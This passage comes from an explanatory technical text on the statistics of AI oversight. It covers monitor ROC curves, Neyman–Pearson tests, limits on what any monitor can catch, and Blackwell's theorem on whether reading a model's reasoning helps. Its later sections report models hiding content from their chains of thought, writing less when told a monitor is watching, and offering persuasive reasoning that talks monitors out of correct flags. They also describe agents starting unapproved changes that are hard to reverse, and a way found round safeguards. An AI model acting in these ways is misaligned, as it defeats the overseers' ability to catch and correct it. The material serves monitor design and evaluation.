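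With finitely many possible models and methods, admissible methods for separate tasks remain admissible when combined, provided the tasks' records are independent and the total loss is the sum of the losses on the tasks. By the theorem, each method is best for its task under some prior that gives every possible model a positive probability. Multiplying these priors gives a joint prior, also without zeros, under which the record of one task carries no information about another. Under that joint prior, the overseer cannot do better than use the chosen method on each task. By the converse of the theorem, the combination is admissible.

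### Misbehavior rates on many tasks

Estimating how often a model misbehaves on each of many kinds of task is a problem much like Stein's. Suppose an overseer audits 225 runs of each of ten tasks, and experience with earlier models suggests a misbehaviour rate of about 10 per cent. Each measured rate then has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the measured rate is 16 per cent on one task and 14 on another, these are 3 and 2 standard errors above 10 per cent. If the squared deviations of the other eight tasks, in the same units, add up to 3, the total is S = 9 + 4 + 3 = 16, and the James–Stein factor is 1 − 8/16 = 1/2. Every estimate moves halfway to 10 per cent, so the 16 becomes 13 and the 14 becomes 12.

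Pulling the measured rates closer together reduces the total error because noise makes them, on average, more scattered than the true rates. The average value of S is the sum of the squared true deviations plus N. The correction is based on the ten tasks as a group, so it doesn't distinguish a rate that is high because of noise from one that is high because the model misbehaves more on that task.

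A simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows that James–Stein can do worse on an unusual case. Nine of the ten true values lie between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth is 4. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average total squared error was 10.12 for the separate estimates and 8.13 for James–Stein. James–Stein did better on each of the first nine values, but on the tenth its average squared error was 2.04, against 1.08 for the separate estimate. In an audit, the tenth value might be the one task on which the model is dangerous, and James–Stein would make that task look safer than it is. Giving that task more weight in the total does not make the separate estimates admissible, because an estimator that is inadmissible under one set of positive weights is inadmissible under all of them. But Stein's result concerns weighted totals, so it gives an overseer who needs an accurate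 figure for each task no reason to abandon the separate estimates.

Audits also produce counts, such as 23 bad runs out of 225, which are only approximately normal. A fixed number of runs has finitely many possible outcomes, and *Stein's paradox is impossible in problems with finite sample space* states the general result in its title. For example, if the model always misbehaves on some tasks and never on the others, the raw rates are exactly right, and any estimator that pulls them together is wrong. So for counts, the James–Stein formula does not dominate the raw rates, even weakly.

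Stein's rule can still be far more accurate than the ordinary estimates on realistic data. Efron and Morris applied the rule and its generalisations to baseball batting averages and to the prevalence of the infection toxoplasmosis, and found that the mean squared error was less than half that of the ordinary estimates. The chapter's version of the baseball example uses the hits of 18 players in their first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to estimate each player's average over the rest of the season. The total squared error of the James–Stein estimates was 28 per cent of that of the raw averages.

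The limited translation estimator is a compromise that can protect unusual cases. It follows James–Stein but never moves an estimate more than a fixed distance from its own measurement. Roberto Clemente, the leading hitter in the baseball data, began with an average of .400 and later hit .346. James–Stein predicted .294. With a limit of one standard error, the prediction was .334, and across all 18 players the limit reduced the James–Stein advantage by only about a tenth.

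## When one monitor catches more at every false alarm rate

In the table of invented risks, each monitor had one catch rate and one false alarm rate. For a real monitor, both rates depend on the threshold the overseer sets for its suspicion score. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but raises more false alarms. To find out whether one monitor dominates another, the overseer has to compare them across all thresholds.

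### The curve of a monitor

To a statistician, a monitor with a threshold is a test of the hypothesis that a case is good. A false alarm is a type I error, a missed bad case is a type II error, and the catch rate is the power of the test. For a threshold t,

F(t) = P(score > t | good case) and C(t) = P(score > t | bad case).

Plotting the catch rate C against the false alarm rate F for every threshold t gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the monitor flags nothing, to the top right corner, where the monitor flags everything. If a monitor flagged cases at random, its curve would be the diagonal between those corners.

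One monitor dominates another when its catch rate C is at least as high at every false alarm rate F and higher at some. This is the earlier definition applied to two possible models, one good and one bad. If a false alarm causes a loss of b and a missed bad case causes a loss of h, the risk is b · F on the good model and h · (1 − C) on the bad one. At any given F, the dominant monitor has the same risk on the good model and the same or lower risk on the bad one, so the overseer can prefer it without knowing b, h or how common bad cases are.

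### Crossing curves

Suppose monitor M catches 60 per cent of bad cases at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, and 70 per cent at a rate of 10 per cent. Monitor N catches 40 per cent and 90 per cent at the same two rates. M catches more at the low rate and N catches more at the high one, so neither dominates.

People often summarise a ROC curve by the area under it, which doesn't show this kind of crossing. If straight lines connect the given points and the corners, the area is 0.92 for N and 0.83 for M. But an overseer who can tolerate false alarms on only 1 in 100 good cases would catch 50% more bad cases with M than with N.

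The overseer could also toss a fair coin for each case, running M at its 1 per cent setting on heads and N at its 10 per cent setting on tails. The false alarm rate is then (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5 per cent and the catch rate is (60 + 90)/2 = 75 per cent. At that false alarm rate, a new monitor that caught 70 per cent would be better than M or N alone, which both catch 65 per cent, but the coin-toss mixture would still dominate it. As with earlier mixtures, this assumes that the model behaves the same way under either monitor.

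Provost and Fawcett (2001) gave the general construction in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. An overseer plots every setting of every available monitor, adds the corners for flagging nothing and flagging everything, and draws the upper edge of the points' convex hull. The overseer can reach any point on this edge by mixing at most two settings, and any setting below it is inadmissible. The resulting hybrid performs at least as well as the best single monitor, whatever weight each kind of error gets and however common bad cases are, and Provost and Fawcett note that it can sometimes do better.

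The string for M and N has corners at flagging nothing, M at 1 per cent, N at 10 per cent and flagging everything. Which of these is best depends on how common bad cases are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is bad and missing it does L times as much harm as a false alarm. Measured in false alarms, the expected harm per 1,000 cases is 9.99 + 0.4L for M at 1 per cent and 99.9 + 0.1L for N at 10 per cent. Flagging nothing is therefore best when L is below about 17, M at 1 per cent when L is between about 17 and 300, N at 10 per cent when L is between about 300 and 9,000, and flagging everything when L is higher still.

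A coin toss wastes information because the overseer sees only one of the two scores. They could run both monitors at their 10 per cent settings and act only when both flag the case. If the monitors' errors are independent, this gives a false alarm rate of 10% × 10% = 1 per cent and a catch rate of 70% × 90% = 63 per cent, which beats M alone. If the monitors tend to raise false alarms on the same good cases, the false alarm rate could be as high as 10 per cent, which would remove the advantage.

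### The best test for one known kind of misbehaviour

Combining monitors cannot raise the curve indefinitely. Suppose the overseer knows the probabilities p₀(x) and p₁(x) of each record x in a good case and in a bad case. The quotient p₁(x)/p₀(x) is the likelihood ratio. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved what is now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma: among all tests with a false alarm rate of at most α, none catches more than a test that flags the records with the highest likelihood ratios.

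The test flags a record if its ratio is above some number k, passes it if the ratio is below k, and flags it with a fixed probability if the ratio equals k. The overseer picks k and that probability so that the false alarm rate is exactly α.

The proof takes a few lines. Let φ*(x) be the probability that this test flags record x, and φ(x) the probability that some rival flags it. Consider the sum over all records

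Σ (φ*(x) − φ(x)) · (p₁(x) − k · p₀(x)).

No term is negative. Where p₁(x) is above k · p₀(x), φ*(x) is 1, so neither bracket is negative. Where p₁(x) is below k · p₀(x), φ*(x) is 0, so neither bracket is positive. Where they are equal, the term is zero. Multiplying out gives

C* − C ≥ k · (α − F),

where C* and C are the two catch rates and F is the rival's false alarm rate. The rival's false alarm rate is at most α, so the right side is at least zero, and C* is at least C.

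A small example has three possible records:

| Record | Share of good cases | Share of bad cases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Odd | 9% | 30% | 3.3 |
| Alarming | 1% | 40% | 40 |

With a limit of 1 per cent false alarms, the best test flags only the alarming records and catches 40 per cent. With a limit of 10 per cent, it also flags all the odd records and catches 70 per cent. With a limit of 5.5 per cent, it flags all the alarming records and a random half of the odd ones, and catches 55 per cent.

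*Accelerating Discovery* (2026), a work on particle physics, derives the same rule with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for finding a maximum under a constraint. In that derivation, k is the number of percentage points a record must add to the catch rate for each point it adds to the false alarm rate.

Researchers have begun to apply the lemma to AI agents. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) uses it as the standard for tests of whether agents are colluding. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies it to rules that block an agent's action before it takes effect, finding the lowest possible rate of wrongful blocks for each rate of missed violations. Because such a rule may randomise at its threshold, the resulting frontier is convex, so choosing at random between two rules on the frontier never improves on it.

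A monitor does not have to compute the likelihood ratio itself. *Know When to Abstain* (2025), a study of when a classifier should decline to answer, notes that any score that rises with the ratio is equally good because it puts the records in the same order. A well-calibrated probability that the case is bad is one such score. The paper also notes that the true ratio is not available in practice, so designers have to approximate it. The lemma therefore describes an upper limit on performance, and a given monitor may fall well short of it.

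### Several kinds of misbehaviour

An overseer rarely knows exactly how a bad model would behave. Sometimes this doesn't matter. Suppose a harmless agent tries to open a forbidden file by accident on 1 step in 100, and a harmful one does so on some larger share q of its steps. If the steps are independent, the likelihood ratio for k attempts in n steps is

(q/0.01)ᵏ · ((1 − q)/0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

which rises with k for every q above 0.01. Counting attempts and flagging high counts is therefore the best test whatever q is. With 100 steps, flagging four or more attempts gives a false alarm rate of 1.8 per cent. It catches 74 per cent of agents with q = 0.05 and 99 per cent of those with q = 0.1, and no other test of the same record with that false alarm rate can do better on either group.

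Statisticians call such a test uniformly most powerful. Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin gave the general condition in 1956. The possible kinds of model must lie on a single scale, and the likelihood ratio of any higher point to any lower one must never fall as some summary of the record rises. A threshold on that summary is then the best test against every kind of model above the cut-off on the scale. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025) note in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* that uniformly most powerful tests exist only in special settings such as this one.

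Usually no single monitor is best when misbehaviour differs in kind and not only in degree. Suppose that 1 per cent of good cases show missing log entries and another 1 per cent show unexplained network traffic. A model that hides its tracks leaves missing entries in 50 per cent of cases and unexplained traffic in 1 per cent. For a model that leaks data, these rates are reversed. If false alarms are limited to 1 per cent, flagging missing entries catches 50 per cent of hiding cases and 1 per cent of leaking cases, and flagging unexplained traffic does the opposite. Choosing between the two tests by coin toss catches 25.5 per cent of each. All three options are admissible, and none is best against both kinds of misbehaviour.

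An overseer who assigns a probability to each kind of bad record can average the kinds into a single distribution, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma then gives the best test for that average. If there are finitely many kinds, every admissible test at a given false alarm rate is best for some such average, by the complete class theorem.

### When good and bad cases look alike

The lemma also leads to a ceiling on what any monitor can catch. For any test, the catch rate minus the false alarm rate is

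C − F = Σ φ(x) · (p₁(x) − p₀(x)).

This sum is largest when the test flags exactly the records that are more common in bad cases. It then equals the total of p₁(x) − p₀(x) over those records, which is the total variation distance between the two distributions. The distance is 0 if good and bad cases produce every record equally often, and 1 if they have no records in common. So

catch rate ≤ false alarm rate + total variation distance.

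At a distance of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, no monitor catches more than 61 per cent. This bound covers every rule that uses the same record, so spending more on building monitors would not raise it. In the example with three records, the distance is (30 − 9) + (40 − 1) = 60 percentage points. The best test reaches the ceiling of 70 per cent at a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, but at 1 per cent it catches only 40 per cent, below the ceiling of 61.

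Taylor and colleagues call an agent monitorable to the extent that an overseer can catch it doing something undesirable. A monitor's catch rate can be low because it uses the record poorly or because the record contains too little to use. Measurements can rule out the second cause but cannot easily confirm it. If N's true catch rate is 90 per cent at a 10 per cent false alarm rate, the distance must be at least 0.8. But a low catch rate doesn't prove that the distance is small, because a better monitor might catch more from the same record.

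The overseer can raise the ceiling only by changing what they observe, for example by judging a model on many tasks together. If the distance on each task is δ and the tasks are independent, the distance over n tasks is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. This bound holds because the good and bad models' records can be generated in pairs that are identical as often as possible. The paired records then match on any one task with probability 1 − δ, and on all n tasks with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ = 0.01, an overseer who wants at most 1 per cent false alarms can catch no more than 2 per cent of bad models from one task, and no more than about 40 per cent from 50 tasks.

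### Thresholds chosen after seeing the score

So far the overseer has fixed the false alarm rate in advance. In practice they may look at the score first and then decide how severe a response it justifies. Chugg and colleagues give the example of an epidemiologist who picks a significance level after seeing the results of a drug trial. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the drug does nothing. Suppose it is 0.01, and the epidemiologist reports a finding at the 1 per cent level. If they would have reported any p-value up to 0.10 in the same way, their real false alarm rate is 10 per cent.

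Chugg and colleagues replace the limit on the false alarm rate with a limit on average loss. In the simplest version, a false alarm at level α causes a loss of 1/α, so an action that requires stronger evidence does more damage when it is mistaken. A rule is safe if its average loss in good cases is at most 1, even when someone chooses the level after seeing the data to maximize the loss. If the level is fixed, the average loss is F/α, so this reduces to the usual requirement that F ≤ α. Setting the level equal to the p-value is not safe, because in good cases a continuous p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes the average of 1/p infinite.

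Safe rules are based on e-values. An e-value is a number computed from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 in good cases. If the overseer acts at level α only when the e-value is at least 1/α, the loss from a false alarm never exceeds the e-value, so the average loss is at most 1. The likelihood ratio is an e-value, because Σ p₀(x) · p₁(x)/p₀(x) = 1. In the example with three records, an alarming record has a ratio of 40, so the overseer can act at any level down to 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. An overseer who had committed to one level in advance could have used 1 per cent, but deciding later requires a less strict level.

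In this setting, a safe rule is inadmissible if another safe rule never has a higher average loss from misses and sometimes has a lower one, over a specified set of ways in which the stakes may depend on the data. Chugg and colleagues find that if the stakes may depend on the data in any way, this criterion eliminates very little, because under mild assumptions every rule whose worst-case average loss is exactly 1 is admissible. With a single fixed loss, they recover the Neyman–Pearson lemma. An overseer who wants to use dominance to narrow the choice of test therefore has a reason to decide beforehand how to respond to each score.

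### Successive generations of a deployed monitor

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a comparison in which a newer monitor caught more, raised fewer false alarms and cost less than an older one. The company's Constitutional Classifiers monitor conversations and block dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They guard against misuse by people rather than a model that misbehaves on its own, but the same statistics apply.

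Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four systems:

- The last-generation system uses separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output.
- The exchange classifier reads the output together with the input.
- The two-stage cascade screens everything with a small classifier and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger one.
- The production system screens with a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activations. It then combines the probe's score with an external classifier's score on suspicious exchanges.

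Human testers attacked each system. In the table below, a serious weakness is an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
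| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

On these figures the production system strictly dominates the last generation. It does not dominate the cascade, which refused less traffic.

Screening in stages helps to explain how compute use could fall without a loss of protection. In the cascade, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes on about a tenth of the traffic. The pair therefore uses about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the large classifier on everything. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without causing refusals, because its flags only send traffic to the large classifier for a second check. The probe uses even less compute, since it reuses the guarded model's own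 calculations. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore gave more protection than either alone.

Anthropic rolled out the newer system in 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals of harmless queries fell from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. This improvement is larger than the one in the table because it is measured from the original 2025 system. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the increase in refusals under that original system as not statistically significant. Compared with the last-generation system in the table, refusals fell from 0.073 to 0.050 per cent.

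Later changes to Anthropic's safeguards show how easily dominance fails. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the company brought back its model Fable 5 in July 2026, after US export controls had forced it to suspend access. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, a new classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often than before. Neither version of the safeguards therefore dominates the other.

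Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that, after a later update, the same model's biology classifier flagged far fewer harmless requests. It says only that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content. To establish dominance, Anthropic would have to show that the catch rate had not fallen at all.

### How measured curves can mislead

Even the production system's clear lead over the last generation rests on only 14 finds. If both systems had the same true rate of serious weaknesses and attempts were independent, a split at least this favourable to the production system would occur about 15 per cent of the time. The last-generation system also guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers changed the testers' questions and rewards between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues argue, in comparing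 the first two systems, that the choice of guarded model matters little. The evidence that the production system costs less is much firmer than the evidence that it catches more. The figures also describe each system at only one setting, so they don't show whether the production system catches more at every false alarm rate.

Low false alarm rates are hard to measure because a test produces few false alarms. If a monitor's true rate is 0.1 per cent, a test on 1,000 good cases will produce one false alarm on average, and more than a third of such tests will produce none. Catch rates are also hard to measure when bad cases are scarce. With 100 bad cases for each of two monitors, measured rates of 60 and 66 per cent differ by less than the standard error of the difference, about 7 percentage points. Noise of this size can make two curves cross when one monitor truly dominates, or put one curve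 above the other when the monitors are equally good. A claim about the whole curve needs an error margin that holds at all thresholds at once, not just at one.

Choosing the best settings on the same cases used to measure the final results tends to make a monitor look better than it is. The convex hull passes through the highest measured points, some of which are high by luck. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for their combinations of classifiers on the test set itself, which favours the combinations, though equal weights worked nearly as well for combining the probe with the small external classifier. An overseer can avoid this bias by choosing settings on one set of cases and measuring the results on another.

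The labels that mark cases as good or bad can be wrong too. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess the safety of each conversation after responding. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, this method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier. If that classifier flagged 80 per cent of the truly harmful conversations and no others, the true catch rate of self-assessment could be anywhere from 62 to 82 per cent. No monitor can score higher on this measure than the classifier that supplies the labels, because any harmful case that only the new monitor finds counts as a false alarm. This matters for self-assessment in particular, since Zhang and colleagues report that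 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

The choice of bad cases can reverse a comparison. Suppose that, at the same false alarm rate, monitor P catches 90 per cent of sabotage and 10 per cent of data theft, while monitor Q catches 60 and 50 per cent. On a test set with four sabotage cases for every theft case, P catches 74 per cent and Q catches 58. On a set with equal numbers, P catches 50 per cent and Q catches 55. If the same pattern held at every false alarm rate, P's curve would lie above Q's on the first test set and below it on the second, although neither monitor dominates. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading*, published by AISI in November 2026, is a case study of how one component of an evaluation can undermine the claim that a monitor is reliable. Plotting a separate curve for each kind of misbehaviour would reveal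 a reversal like the one between P and Q, but this would require enough test cases of every kind and could not cover kinds that nobody thought to include.

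## When giving the overseer more to read helps, and when it hurts

A monitor's record limits how much it can catch, so an overseer who wants to raise that limit has to observe more. A simple dominance argument suggests that reading more cannot make the overseer worse off, whatever model they face. An overseer who reads both a model's actions and its written reasoning can always ignore the reasoning and decide as if they had read only the actions, so they keep every option they had and gain new ones. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) describes this as well known in control theory.

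Yet in the table of invented risks, the action-and-reasoning monitor has a risk of 50 on the persuasive model, while the action monitor, which reads less, has a risk of 30. This is consistent with the argument, which concerns the best possible use of a record. The table gives the risks of particular monitors, and the action-and-reasoning monitor relies on untrustworthy reasoning.

### Blackwell's theorem

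The statistician David Blackwell made the argument exact in papers of 1951 and 1953. A signal is whatever the overseer observes, and the chance of each value depends on which possible model they face. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other by adding noise that does not depend on the truth. A summary is a garbling of the full record if the summariser sees only that record and treats it the same way whether or not the case is safe. A summary by the overseen model may not be a garbling, because the model could mention a plan that appears nowhere in the record.

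QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* presents the theorem as an equivalence. For two signals X and Y, the following conditions always hold together or fail together:

- Y is a garbling of X.
- Whatever the available decisions and their losses, an overseer who sees X can achieve every row of risks that an overseer who sees Y can achieve.
- X leaves the overseer, on average, with no more uncertainty than Y does, under every prior and every concave measure of uncertainty, such as entropy.

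The step from the first condition to the second is easy to prove. Let P(x | m) be the chance that model m leaves the full record x, and G(y | x) the chance that the noise turns x into y. Take any method d that reads only y. An overseer who has x can imitate it by drawing a y with the probabilities G(y | x) and then making the decision d(y). The risk of this imitation on model m is

Σ P(x | m) · G(y | x) · L(m, d(y)) = Σ P(y | m) · L(m, d(y)) = R(m, d),

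where the first sum runs over all x and y, and the second over all y. The imitation has the same risk as d on every possible model. It works only because G does not depend on m. If the noise depended on the truth, the overseer would have to know the truth in order to reproduce it.

The converse is harder to prove. If Y is not a garbling of X, the reader of Y can do better than the reader of X in some decision problem. The proof uses separating hyperplanes, as does the proof of the complete class theorem.

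Blackwell's theorem compares lists of achievable methods, so it does not imply that an overseer who uses the richer signal well will have a lower risk on every model. For example, an overseer who thinks the transparent model is four times as likely as the persuasive one should prefer the action-and-reasoning monitor to the action monitor, even though this choice raises their risk on the persuasive model.

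### Two possible truths

The comparison is simpler when a case can only be safe or unsafe. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World*, proves that it is then enough to check problems with two actions, such as accepting and blocking, where only the relative severity of the two errors varies between problems. The ranking does not depend on how common unsafe cases are. If the signals have finitely many values, only finitely many severity ratios need checking.

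One signal is at least as informative as another exactly when its ROC curve lies on or above the other's everywhere, provided that each curve shows the best use of its signal, including mixtures of thresholds. Each cost ratio corresponds to a slope, and a line of that slope touches the curve at the best threshold. A signal whose curve is never below the other's therefore does at least as well at every cost ratio, but if its curve dips below the other's anywhere, it does worse at some cost ratio.

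Most pairs of signals fail this test. The curves of monitors M and N in the previous section cross, so neither monitor's score can be a garbling of the other's. Different kinds of record are usually hard to rank too. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation to describe three monitors the company tested on its model GPT-6 Astra. A reasoning-only monitor reads the model's inputs and chain of thought. An action-only monitor reads the inputs, outputs and tool use. A full-context monitor reads all of this. The full-context record ranks at least as high as either of the others, because its reader could discard the extra material. The theorem doesn't guarantee a ranking between the action-only and reasoning-only records, since neither contains the other.

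### A summary against the full record

Suppose a reader of the full record flags 90 per cent of unsafe cases and 20 per cent of safe ones. Reading a summary instead reverses the reader's decision to flag or not at random, one time in ten. A reader of the summary then flags 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 82 per cent of unsafe cases and 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 26 per cent of safe ones. Suppose also that 10 per cent of cases are unsafe, and that a miss has a loss of 100 and a false alarm a loss of 10. These figures, like the risks in the earlier table, are invented.

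| Method | Unsafe cases flagged | Safe cases flagged | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 90% | 20% | 2.80 |
| Summary | 82% | 26% | 4.14 |
| Full record, reader talked out of half the correct flags | 45% | 20% | 7.30 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 9.00 |

For the full record, the average is 2.8, with 1 from misses (0.1 · 0.1 · 100) and 1.8 from false alarms (0.9 · 0.2 · 10). For the summary, it is 4.14, with 1.8 from misses and 2.34 from false alarms.

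The full record also changes the overseer's beliefs more than the summary does. With the full record, a flag raises the probability that a case is unsafe from 10 per cent to 33 per cent, and no flag lowers it to 1.4 per cent. With the summary, these probabilities are 26 and 2.6 per cent. No further processing of the summary can recover the original flag, because the overseer would have to reverse the summary's flag with a probability of −12.5 per cent.

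Now suppose the full record contains reasoning that persuades the reader to drop half of the correct flags. The catch rate falls to 45 per cent and the average loss rises to 7.3, so the summary is now better, even though the record contains as much information as before. More generally, if the reader drops a share f of the correct flags, the average loss is 2.8 + 9f, which exceeds the summary's 4.14 once f passes about 15 per cent.

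### Readers who draw the wrong conclusion

Blackwell's theorem guarantees that some method makes good use of the full record. It does not guarantee that the overseer's monitor is that method.

A reader can reason consistently from a false belief and still go wrong. Suppose the reader believes that a reassuring explanation accompanies nine in ten flagged safe cases but only one in ten flagged unsafe ones. Seeing the explanation would lower the reader's estimate of the probability that a flagged case is unsafe from 33 per cent to about 5. Since blocking is worthwhile only above 1/11, or about 9 per cent, the reader lets the case through. They expect the explanations to reduce their average loss from 2.8 to about 2.1. But if half of the flagged unsafe cases in fact come with such an explanation, the true probability is about 22 per cent, and the average loss rises to about 5.7. With the right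 belief, the reader would have blocked every flagged case, and reading the explanations would not have increased the average loss.

Experiments show that giving AI monitors more to read can make them perform worse. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue that something had gone wrong. In another study, from January 2026, monitors that read filtered records outperformed monitors that read full ones in seven of eight pairings of monitor and setting. Judges face a similar risk when they hear a single AI adviser argue for a wrong answer. Debate is supposed to reduce that risk.

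Blackwell's theorem still holds, but these failures remove the usual reason for applying it. An overseer cannot infer from a record's content that a particular reader will do better with more of it, and so has to test the reader on unsafe cases that come with reassuring reasoning.

### The price of reading

The imitation argument also assumes that reading uses no resources. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another, so each extra page uses expensive computing time. When people do the reading, it also takes their attention.

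In the worked example, the full record saves 4.14 − 2.8 = 1.34 per case. If the summary is free and reading the full record costs more than 1.34 per case, the summary is the better of the two, even for a perfect reader.

The overseer could also read the full record only when the summary raises a flag, and block only if the full record confirms it. This method catches 0.9 · 0.9 = 81 per cent of unsafe cases and flags 0.2 · 0.9 = 18 per cent of safe ones, for an average loss of 3.52 before the cost of reading. The overseer reads about 32 per cent of the full records. If reading one costs c, the three totals are

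- 2.8 + c for always reading the full record;
- 3.52 + 0.316c for reading it after a flag;
- 4.14 for reading only the summary.

Always reading is best when c is below about 1.05, and reading only the summary is best when c is above about 1.96. Between those values, reading after a flag is best. Anthropic's two-stage cascade saves compute in the same way.

### Records that depend on their readers

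The proof uses the same probabilities P(x | m) for both overseers. A model that knows someone will read its reasoning may write something different, which changes these probabilities. An overseer who reads the new record can ignore parts of it, but cannot recover what the model would have written without a reader.

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, also covers developers' evidence of this. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Models may also suspect that someone is reading their reasoning without being told. In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

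Models' ability to act on such knowledge appears limited but growing. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that frontier models had little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought, and that this control fell quickly with further training after the initial stage. AISI's December results are less reassuring, because recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, so it measures what models can do, not how often they do it unprompted. Developers can also change what models write, for instance by penalising some kinds of written reasoning during training.

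### More information in games

Once a model adapts to its overseer, the two are playing a game. In a zero-sum game, where one player gains exactly what the other loses, more information still cannot hurt the player who receives it. Each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent. A player who learns more can keep using that strategy, and the guarantee holds even if the opponent knows about the new information and adapts.

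In 2008, the economist Marcin Pęski showed exactly when one arrangement of who observes what is at least as good for a player as another in every finite zero-sum game. This is true if and only if the two arrangements become identical after adding suitable noise to that player's signal in the better arrangement and to the opponent's signal in the worse one. A player therefore benefits from knowing more, from an opponent who knows less, or from both. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend the result to a broad class of infinite games.

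This theorem would apply to a model that acted only to maximise the overseer's loss. Other models' objectives may partly overlap with the overseer's, since both may lose when the overseer blocks useful work. The game is then not zero-sum, and more information can hurt. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give an example in which two players guess in turn whether a card is red or black, and the second hears the first player's guess. If the guesses match, each player receives $2. If they differ, the player who is right receives $6 and the other receives nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the colour the first did not, and each receives $3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each receives only $2.

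*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) discusses a case in which only one player learns more. Two manufacturers choose how much of the same product to make. For example, suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus the total quantity. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If the second manufacturer instead sees the first one's choice before making her own, the first makes 6 units. Her best reply is to make 3, which leaves a price of 3, so he earns 18 and she earns 9, down from 16.

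She would like to ignore what she saw and make 4 units as before, but she would then earn only 8. Her rival knows this, so a threat to ignore him is not credible. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost any game, some small change to the game's parameters gives a player more information and a lower expected payoff, unless one restricts in advance which changes are possible.

An overseer could be in the second manufacturer's position if an agent starts an unapproved change that is easier to finish than to reverse. Once the overseer sees how far the change has gone, they let the agent finish, and an agent that expects this has a reason to start. A binding rule to reverse every unapproved change would remove that reason. Similarly, the second manufacturer would get her 16 back if she could bind herself in advance to making 4 units whatever she saw, and her rival knew it. The extra information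 hurts her only because she can't commit to how she will use it.

### What written reasoning is still worth

Even an overseer who meets every premise gains nothing from reading reasoning that carries no information. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains why models' written reasoning has carried a good deal of information. Nearly all frontier systems use the Transformer architecture, which processes text through a stack of layers. As the model produces each piece of text, information can move only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a late layer's result in an early layer, the model has to write the result down and read it back in. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, and the longest sequences of calculation have to pass through it.

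Models now need this memory less. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the figure was at most about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and separately put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Its researchers had previously expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of tasks models could complete without written working had doubled roughly every year. At that rate, the rise from 6 to 40 minutes would have taken more than two and a half years.

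If a model can plan a harmful act within this limit, its reasoning may contain no trace of the plan. For such an act, the model resembles the quiet model in the table. Plans that take longer to work out should still leave some trace in the reasoning.

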